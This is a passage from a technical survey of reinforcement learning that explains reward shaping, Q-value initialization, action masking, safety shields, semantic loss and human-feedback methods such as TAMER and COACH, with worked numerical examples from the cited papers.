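The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy can collect from it. For the robot in the five rooms, this is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the first four rooms, and 0 once the attempt is over. In the first room, the correct door earns an extra 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and the wrong door earns 0 − 0.729 = −0.729. In the other rooms, the correct door also earns a total of 0 and the wrong one brings an immediate penalty. If all Q-values start at 0, the robot repeats a wrong door only through random exploration, so after four failures it prefers the correct door in every room. Without shaping, it needed about 30 episodes. To set these potentials, the designer needs to know how many rooms are left, but not which doors are correct.

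*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a simpler change, raising the starting Q-values by Φ(*s*), has the same effect as the extra rewards. If a learner with raised starting values and a learner with extra rewards go through the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount. For example, the robot with raised values starts with 0.729 for both doors in the first room. When it takes the wrong door and gets nothing, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers that door's value by 0.3645. For the robot with extra rewards, the same mistake lowers the value from 0 to −0.3645.

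Wiewiora's proof extends this to all later updates by induction. As long as the two tables differ only by Φ, the extra reward in one learner's update exactly matches the effect of the higher values in the other's. The difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values, as almost all common rules do.

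Shaping helps because the potential acts as a first guess about the value of each state, which experience then corrects like any other estimate. Its effect, like that of starting values, depends on whether it leads the agent to explore well. For agents that store Q-values in a table, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values and leaving the reward alone. That is harder with a neural network, where one set of weights produces all the Q-values. The proof that shaping is equivalent to setting starting values doesn't cover such networks, and shaping remains the more practical way to supply the guess.

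### Slow learning and unsafe endings

Potential-based reward shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an agent may still take a very long time to learn it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent the ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

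High starting values keep the agent trying new actions, just as a penalty for every action does. Low starting values can make it repeat actions it has already tried, even bad ones. Suppose γ is 0.95 and every Q-value starts at −1. Near the starting corner, a step away from the goal earns about −0.009 and leads to a square whose value is also −1. The update moves that action's Q-value towards −0.009 + 0.95 × (−1), or about −0.96. This is higher than −1, so the agent now prefers a step in the wrong direction to all the actions it hasn't tried.

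Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift all the potentials by a constant. In theory this doesn't change the best policy, but it does change the reward for each step, so a designer can use it to offset unsuitable starting values or a fixed penalty per step. In a test where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, only two of the shifts they tried led to policies that solved the task reliably, and the one that exactly offset the penalty per step gave the best policies.

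But the shift causes a problem when episodes end. With γ at 0.95, lowering every potential by 20 adds 1 to the reward for each step, which offsets a penalty of 1. The state in which an episode ends must keep a potential of 0, so the agent also earns about 20 for ending the episode anywhere, even by running out of time. In the grid, some agents learned very quickly with this shift, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

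The potential of the last state must be 0 because the agent never leaves it, so no later step cancels the bonus. Suppose every wrong door leads to the street, and a designer gives both the street and the fifth room a potential of 4. Before subtracting the first room's potential, which is the same for both routes, taking the first wrong door earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Walking to the fifth room earns 0.729 for the task and 0.656 × 4 = 2.62 from the potential, a total of 3.35. The robot therefore learns to walk out into the street, because that earns more. If both final potentials are 0, leaving earns 0 and the full route earns 0.729, as before.

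### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

People usually have advice about actions, such as "go right or down", and may not know what number to give each state. Adding a reward for the advised actions risks creating a loop like the one in the bicycle example. Writing the advice as potentials can make it cancel out. For example, if an expert gives an action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states and the agent takes it in both, the difference between the potentials is 0 (ignoring discounting), so the agent receives no hint.

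Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let people specify the extra reward directly and have the agent work out the potentials. They built on two earlier extensions of the theorem, one allowing potentials for state-action pairs and the other allowing potentials that change during training. Changing potentials still cancel as long as the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving.

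Call the expert's reward *R*†. While the agent learns its ordinary Q-values, it also learns a second set of values, Φ, from the negative of the expert's reward. Once these have settled, the average values satisfy

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranging gives γΦ(*s′*,*a′*) − Φ(*s*,*a*) = *R*†(*s*,*a*). The difference in potentials is, on average, the reward the expert asked for.

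They tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. When they added the bonus directly to the task reward, the agent found a loop and got worse with practice. An agent using the learned potentials learned much faster than one without advice. The method also did better than several alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning.

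All of this advice was good, so the experiments didn't test whether bad advice could change the final policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that it couldn't if the potentials started at 0. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the argument. In the original proof, Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the extra rewards from the first moment of training, so they concluded that shaping changes the Q-values only by the initial potentials. But the agent also chooses actions later, when the Q-values differ from the true ones by the current potentials. These may not be 0, and they can differ between actions in the same state.

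Suppose the correct action is worth 0.5 and a second action is worth 0.4, but an expert wrongly rewards the second. The learned potential might be 0 for the correct action and −0.5 for the second. Subtracting these potentials gives shaped values of 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent chooses the wrong action. Ordinary shaping can't cause this error because it uses the same potential for every action in a state.

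Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem in a grid of four squares, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. Adding the current potentials back before each choice corrected the final policy, but even with good advice, the agent then learned more slowly than one given no advice. The potentials of advised actions kept falling during training, so the agent subtracted more for those actions than it had earned for them.

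Their replacement method leaves the reward alone. The agent learns the task's Q-values and the advice values Φ separately, and chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The minus sign is there because Φ comes from the negative of the expert's reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice has no influence. This agent found the best route despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent in both the 20-by-20 grid and the pole task.

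The researchers chose how quickly the advice faded according to its quality. In the small grid, bad advice lasted 5 episodes and good advice lasted 50. Someone who already knew the advice was bad would not give it, so these results probably overstate how well the method would do in practice. The guarantee doesn't depend on how quickly the advice fades, provided that it does fade and the agent keeps learning afterwards.

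### How much practice a hint can save

The theorem covers only the final policy, and for years there was little theory about learning speed. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) provides a theory for agents that explore systematically. Such an agent normally gives a bonus to every rarely visited state, and in the worst case it has to visit all of them. The paper assumes that someone provides a rough estimate of each state's value, along with a factor β that limits how far the estimate can fall below the true value.

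Suppose the estimate for a state is 0.2 and β is 2. The state is then worth at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so an agent that can already collect 0.5 elsewhere need not explore it. The algorithm uses the estimates to cap the agent's optimistic predictions of state values and to shrink the exploration bonuses for unpromising states. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good hint can rule out the half without the goal. The bound on the reward lost during learning then depends mainly on the number of states that remain.

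*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an algorithm closer to ordinary Q-learning. Its bound grows much more slowly with episode length for actions that a potential rules out, and matches the bound without shaping for the rest.

Other analyses concern the delay before an agent gets useful information. Bahrpeyma describes work by Laud and DeJong, who define the *reward horizon* as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment. In a simple task analysed in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the distance to the goal if the agent has only the task reward. An exploration bonus reduces this to roughly quadratic growth,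 and adding shaping makes it linear. The agent in that analysis learned its own extra rewards, so the result shows how much good shaping can speed up learning, but not whether a person could supply such shaping.

These savings require a good hint. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) points out that earlier theory assumed someone had already provided a sufficiently accurate hint, and looks for ways to learn one from data. In practice, according to Gupta and colleagues, designers rarely use potentials and mostly write rewards by hand, adjusting them until the behaviour looks right.

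### Rewards written by language models

A language model can do much of this writing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of the simulator, and asked it to write a reward function as a program. Their system, Eureka, works in rounds:

1. The model writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. The system trains an agent with each one and measures how well the agent does the actual task.
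3. The model receives the best candidate, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The researchers ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times for each task. When the model received only the task score, without the record of the separate parts, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The average improvement was 52 per cent, on a scale that compares each result with the gap between the expert's reward and the bare task reward. The benchmark's designers had tuned the training settings for the original rewards, which favoured the experts, but Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task and keep the best. It saved the designer's effort by using far more simulated practice, which is sensible only where practice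 is quick and easy to run.

To test whether people could still contribute, Ma and colleagues started the search from the expert's reward, instead of letting GPT-4 write the first one, on several tasks for a pair of robot hands. The resulting rewards worked better than both the expert's reward and Eureka's own on every task, even where the expert's was poor. The researchers suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter, such as the distance between a hand and an object, but less good at combining them into a reward.

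In another test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. The resulting runner was slightly slower but more stable than the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it. The task score measured speed but not whether the gait looked safe, so the person's feedback added information that the automatic search could not have gotten from the score.

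The bicycle's problem remains even though language models have improved greatly since GPT-4. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards it studies, which language models wrote, don't follow the formula for potentials, so nothing guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Bonuses given at every step are especially risky because they can reward delay. For example, suppose a robot gets 10 for opening a drawer, which ends the attempt, and 0.5 for each step its hand is near the handle. If it can stay there for 90 steps, it gets 45 without opening the drawer. A bonus given only once, for reaching the handle, avoids this but can still change which route the robot learns to take.

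If the written reward replaces the task reward, as it did in Eureka, the theorem doesn't apply. Bahrpeyma puts such rewards in the same class as proxy rewards learned from people's judgments, where any guarantee needs a separate proof. Eureka used an independent task score to discard rewards that led to bad behaviour. Where the task reward is available, a designer could instead ask the language model to write a potential and use Ng and colleagues' formula to turn it into a reward. Bahrpeyma sees a similar pattern in other adaptive methods and calls it "learn the potential, not the reward". A badly written potential could still slow learning, but the robot would gain nothing by waiting at the drawer.

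## Limits on actions and outputs

An agent can learn to overcome a bad potential or revise a rule inserted into its network, but some knowledge should not be open to revision. A chess program gains nothing by testing whether a pawn can move backwards, and a robot at the top of a staircase should not test what happens if it rolls forward. In such cases, a designer can remove the forbidden actions from the agent's options. A softer method, common when a model produces labels instead of actions, is to penalize outputs that break a known rule.

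### Removing invalid actions

Many games have a long list of actions, but only a few are possible at any moment. One well-known agent for Dota 2, a team battle game, used a list of 1,837,080 actions. One action might be buying an item, which is impossible without enough gold. *Action masking* marks the actions that are currently possible and makes the agent choose among them.

The robot that had to guess 20 doors in a row needed about a million attempts. If a mask removes the wrong door in ten of the rooms, the robot has only ten doors left to guess, which takes about a thousand attempts.

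Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how masking works in agents that learn a policy directly instead of learning Q-values. A network gives each action *i* a score *l*ᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

If four actions all have a score of 1, each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the third action is invalid. The mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, so its probability drops to almost zero and the probabilities of the other three rise to a third each.

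The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Huang and Ontañón proved that the second update is correct for the masked policy. But the invalid action's score does not change, so the agent learns nothing about that action.

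They tested masking in a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources and carries them back to a base. The agent first has to pick the square of the unit it wants to command. Usually only two squares hold such a unit, so a random pick is much less likely to be valid on larger maps. Some agents had a mask for this choice, while others could pick any square but received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table shows the average reward per game at the end of training, with the penalized agents' results taken from the best of the four penalties for each map.

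| Map size | Chance that a random pick is valid | With mask | With best penalty | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Agents with a mask found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, agents penalized for invalid actions took between about 8,000 and 17,000 steps to find their first reward, and did not improve after that. Agents with the largest penalty, one point per invalid action, earned nothing even on the smallest map, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from trying things.

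The last column shows how agents performed when the researchers removed the mask after training. Because the agents had never learned about invalid actions, those on the largest map wasted about 150 of the 200 actions in a game on invalid squares. They still did far better than agents trained with penalties, but a designer who trains with a mask should plan to keep it.

Two later papers try to explain why agents learn so poorly from penalties. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) points out that whether an action is allowed is a fixed fact, whereas rewards are noisy. A penalty mixes the two, so the agent treats a fact it could learn at once as one more noisy reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a second problem. A network uses the same features in many situations, so learning to avoid an action where it is invalid also makes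 the network less likely to choose that action in situations it has never visited. For example, an agent that starts with too little gold to buy anything might learn not to buy, and still not buy once it has enough.

Masks are harder to impose on an agent that writes its actions as text. *VAM* (2026) gives a chess-playing language model a written list of permitted moves. If the model chooses a move outside the list, it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. This method matches a true mask only as the penalty approaches infinity.

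### Shields that plan ahead

Masking only the actions that are currently invalid doesn't stop an agent from taking a valid action that leads to disaster later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes in advance which actions would make a later accident impossible to rule out, and uses the result to build a filter called a *shield*.

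One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. *G* stands for "always" and *X* for "at the next step", here one second later. Two of the conditions are

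$$G(\text{level} < 100)$$

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

The second means that a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for two more steps.

The designer also supplies a coarse model of the tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn about for itself. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who can pick any flow within these ranges:

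1. It starts with every combination of water level and recent valve settings that obeys the rules.
2. It removes each combination from which the opponent could force a violation at the next step, whatever the agent does.
3. It treats the removed combinations as violations too, and repeats the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

The agent can stay safe forever from every remaining combination. The shield allows only valve settings that are certain to lead to another remaining combination. For example, it doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and take a tank holding 94 litres to the forbidden 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the agent may reopen a closed valve.

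A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions, which works like a mask. If it acts after, it lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones. The designer can then penalize the agent for the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the agent may go on choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

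Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task, and no shielded agent broke a safety rule. The effect on learning speed varied. In the water tank task, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. A simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but the agent's score improved no faster than without it.

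The shield's design also mattered. In one grid, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. The agent found the best route in only one version, where it ranked three actions at each step, the shield carried out the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the unsafe ones.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the designer's model. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank, and the shield would allow it. Wrong rules may also be hard to spot. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that shields' decisions are often about as hard to interpret as those of the learned systems they protect, because algorithms compute the shields automatically.

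### Shields for uncertain environments

On a slippery floor, almost any step carries some risk, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe might block everything. Newer shields instead limit the probability of an accident. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The software blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. If all actions are above the limit, it allows only the least risky ones.

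In a test on a grid where the agent could slip into lava, a shielded agent with a risk limit of 1 or 0.1 per cent earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The designer has to supply a model with the right probabilities, and the software can only handle environments with few states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) shows that a probabilistic shield can come with a strict safety guarantee for both training and testing when the safety-relevant part of the environment is known.

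*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. The agent estimates the probabilities while it trains. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show the true risk to be 10 per cent. The agent is therefore allowed to ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and pick any action at random, which makes training less safe.

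Caution greatly reduced the reward in one of their tests, where the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reward of 30.4 but crashed in 99 per cent of episodes. A shield based on the true probabilities cut the crash rate to 4.5 per cent and the reward to 19.9. The cautious learned shield was about as safe, but the reward fell to 8.3.

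A shield can also look too few steps ahead. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then followed the chosen road for 100 steps. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead kept the agent on the safe road, where it earned a reward of 5.1 and had no accidents. When the shield looked only 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road, earned 9.6 and had accidents in 40 per cent of episodes, just as it did with no shield.

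### Choosing between candidate limits

People often know what kind of limit would help but not the details. The designer of a movie recommender may believe that users like variety, but that could mean three different genres in the last five suggestions, or four in the last ten. A limit that is too tight rules out the best policy, and an agent that can't break the limit will never discover that a better policy exists.

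Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer supply many candidate limits, including no limit at all. The method trains a separate learner under each one. Before every episode, it picks the learner with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the learner's average reward so far on a scale from 0 to 1, *t* is the number of episodes and *n* is the number of times the method has picked this learner. The second term favours learners with few trials. After 100 episodes, a learner with an average of 0.6 over 50 trials gets 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90, while one with an average of 0.2 over 5 trials gets 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16. The method therefore tries the worse learner again. All learners can use the resulting experience, as far as their own limits allow.

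On its own, this rule uses many episodes on bad limits, so the method also drops some learners permanently. It drops a learner if its value estimates have stopped changing, another learner gets more reward on average, and a remaining learner has a looser limit that allows everything the dropped learner's limit did. Because of the last condition, dropping a learner by mistake never rules out the best policy.

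The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments:

- A tutoring system chooses among 51 algebra problems for a simulated student. The 13 candidate limits are maps of which problems a student must master before which others.
- A recommender chooses among five movie genres. The 12 candidates demand different amounts of variety.
- A doctor's assistant chooses among four HIV treatments. The seven candidates come from the best policies for other groups of patients.
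- A spacecraft has to land using four engine commands. The ten candidates come from the policies of simulated pilots with different levels of skill.

The next table gives the average number of episodes needed to reach 90 per cent of the highest reward anyone observed.

| Task | Selection and elimination | Selection only | No limits | Best limit known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 790 | 2,410 | about 16,000 | 360 |
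| Movies | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Landing | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |

The full method beat learning without limits in every task, by the widest margin where there were the most actions to choose from. Without elimination, the candidate limits made learning slower than having no limits in two of the four tasks. In the tutoring task, the researchers also trained an agent under the tightest limit alone, and it quickly settled at a reward far below the best.

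These figures are weaker evidence about human knowledge than they seem. The researchers generated the tutoring limits automatically and took the HIV and landing limits from policies that a computer had already learned. Only the movie limits came directly from an idea a person might have about the task, and they saved the least, about a third of the episodes.

The method is also unsuitable for safety rules, which Mu and colleagues explicitly distinguish from their own. It evaluates limits by reward, so in Brorholt and colleagues' two-road example it would drop the limit that keeps the agent on the safe road.

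### Penalizing outputs that break a rule

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct labels, can use logical limits too. A picture of a single digit shows exactly one of ten digits, and the steps of a route have to connect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn such facts into a penalty called *semantic loss*. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's outputs satisfy the constraint:

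$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha}\; \prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

Here α is the constraint, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to label *i*, and the sum covers every combination *x* of true and false labels that satisfies α. Training minimizes the ordinary error plus this penalty times a weight that the designer chooses.

Under the constraint "exactly one of two labels is true", a model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 chance of satisfying the constraint, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the loss falls to about 0.20. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss. The constraint therefore pushes the model to give one label a high probability and the other a low one, but contains no information about which label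 is right.

That information has to come from labelled examples, though a few may be enough. Xu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, only 100 of which had labels. Semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent by also training it to make confident predictions on the thousands of pictures without labels. A simpler penalty for uncertain predictions reached 96.3 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on logic. When every picture had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36 per cent against 99.34), since a network that fits its labels already satisfies the constraint.

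Logical constraints help more when the outputs have to fit together. In another experiment, a network had to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points in a small grid, and the constraint was that the marked connections form a path between those points.

| | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual connections correct | 85.9% | 83.1% |
| Output is a valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
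| Whole path correct | 5.6% | 28.5% |

The network became slightly less accurate on single connections but produced ten times as many valid paths. Because the constraint is only a penalty, three in ten outputs still violated it. More than half of the valid paths were incorrect.

More recent results also suggest that the benefit depends on how much the constraint rules out. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) had language models write the formulas. Even when the formulas were equivalent to the intended ones, semantic loss changed the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.02. On sudoku, where the rules exclude almost every way of filling the grid, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15.

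For long outputs, the sum in the formula can have too many terms to compute. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) avoids this problem for language models by applying the constraint only to texts close to one the model has just produced. GPT-2, an early language model, produced less toxic text with this method than with the best competing training methods of the time.

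A large number of permitted combinations also makes it harder to find the right one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) warns that a model may satisfy a formula while attaching the wrong concepts to its symbols. In *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space*, Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026) narrow the choice by adding the knowledge that inputs a network represents similarly probably share a label. If the network represents two pictures similarly, their method discards combinations that label them differently. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved three existing systems by up to 48, 53 and 8 per cent respectively.

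## Human praise, criticism and suggested actions during training

Watching an agent and pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad" takes far less preparation than working out a mask or a logical rule in advance. But the designer still has to decide how the agent should interpret each press.

A robot can interpret a trainer's praise in several ways, and each changes its policy differently. Suppose the trainer presses "good" as the robot enters the third of five rooms. The robot could treat the press as a reward to collect, a rating to predict, a sign that it did better than usual, or evidence that it chose the correct door.

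### Praise as a reward

The simplest method adds 1 to the task reward for "good" and subtracts 1 for "bad". This can make the learner go in circles, as the bicycle did, if a trainer praises every step towards the goal and stays silent about steps back. Trainers can easily do this because they tend to praise more than they criticise, according to earlier studies cited in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015).

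In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues trained agents with feedback from a simulated teacher. When the feedback was rare or sometimes wrong, an agent playing Pac-Man got stuck in a loop, moving back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached. In Frogger, where the player crosses a busy road, the researchers had to keep the reward for praise at 1 to avoid endless loops, even though a successful crossing earned 500.

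A trainer's feedback can work as a reward if it is consistent. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 method that gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval. The agent learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent, but worse ones when the trainer's standards shifted.

People seem to give feedback more as comments on a learner's actions than as rewards for it to maximize. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports evidence of this from two experiments in which people trained virtual animals, judging isolated actions in one and a learner that changed over time in the other.

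### Predicting the trainer's approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(*s*,*a*) that predicts the trainer's feedback for action *a* in state *s*, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores the task reward. It also doesn't add up future praise, so it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more of it.

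The agent doesn't need to look ahead because the trainer already has. In the five rooms, a reliable trainer needs to press a button only once per room. Approval raises the prediction for the door the robot took, and disapproval lowers it below the prediction for the other door. Four presses therefore teach the robot the whole route, which it took about 30 episodes to learn from the task reward alone.

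Disapproval also makes the agent explore, because it lowers the prediction for one action until another action's is higher. But the agent may never try a good action that the trainer hasn't thought of. The agent learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may not be watching.

In fast tasks, the agent has already taken other actions by the time the trainer reacts. TAMER divides each piece of feedback among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. Knox and Stone tested this in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

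If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier and nobody reacts that quickly. The previous action ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press. Only 0.1 seconds of it falls within the 0.4-second window, so it gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 of the credit. The two actions before that lie entirely inside the window and get 0.375 each. The agent compares the press with the average of its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit, and the correction depends most on the actions with the most credit.

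Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, and nine trained agents to play Tetris. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. A competing method that learned from the game's own reward cleared 5 lines by that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods learned nothing in their first hundred games but eventually cleared far more lines, and one cleared 586,103 after 3,000 games. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

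In Mountain Car, the trainers' agents beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five episodes, and then the learner caught up. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the reinforcement learner. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Learning to bowl from the screen

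The original TAMER used a weighted sum of hand-chosen measurements. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from the screen. A network this large would normally need far more feedback than a person can give, so the researchers first trained part of it, without human input, to compress two screen images into 100 numbers. Human feedback then only had to train a small network on top. The agent also stored each piece of feedback and learned from it repeatedly.

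Nine people each practiced for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 presses per session. Within seven minutes, the agents' average score passed their trainers' average. By the end, six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three played about as well. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and earlier researchers had found that such methods still did badly after 50 to 100 million steps. The original TAMER also failed with nine other trainers, probably because a weighted sum of pixels can't represent what the trainer is judging.

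The assumed delay mattered here too. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so Warnell and colleagues spread the credit from each press over actions from roughly the previous four seconds. When they assumed shorter delays, agents scored lower because too little of the credit went to the throw. They tested only Bowling, which suits the method well because a person can see within seconds whether a throw was good.

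### Praise relative to current behaviour

TAMER works best if a trainer always rates the same action the same way. Knox and Stone suspected that people instead raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by having people recruited online train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

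The researchers scripted the dog's movements. In the first two rounds, it walked straight across the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and people rated its first step from −50 to 50. On average, they praised the step if the dog had previously crossed the green squares (9.8) and criticized it if the dog had already been taking the detour (−18.3) or the best route (−10.8).

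MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage* of an action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here the Q-value assumes that the agent follows its current policy after taking action *a*. *V*(*s*) is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0.2, the detour 0.6 and the best route 1. The detour's advantage is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, but 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for a dog that always takes the best route.

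The advantage also explains why people stop praising what has become routine. If the dog takes the best route half the time and the detour otherwise, *V* is 0.8 and the best route has an advantage of 0.2. The advantage drops to 0.04 when the dog takes the best route nine times out of ten, and to zero when it always does. Tired trainers also give less feedback, but tiredness doesn't explain why the same step earned praise from one group and criticism from another. The model isn't exact, because a dog that always takes the detour should get zero for taking it again, but people gave it the lowest average feedback.

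Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback *f* where a standard reinforcement learning method would use its own estimate of the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

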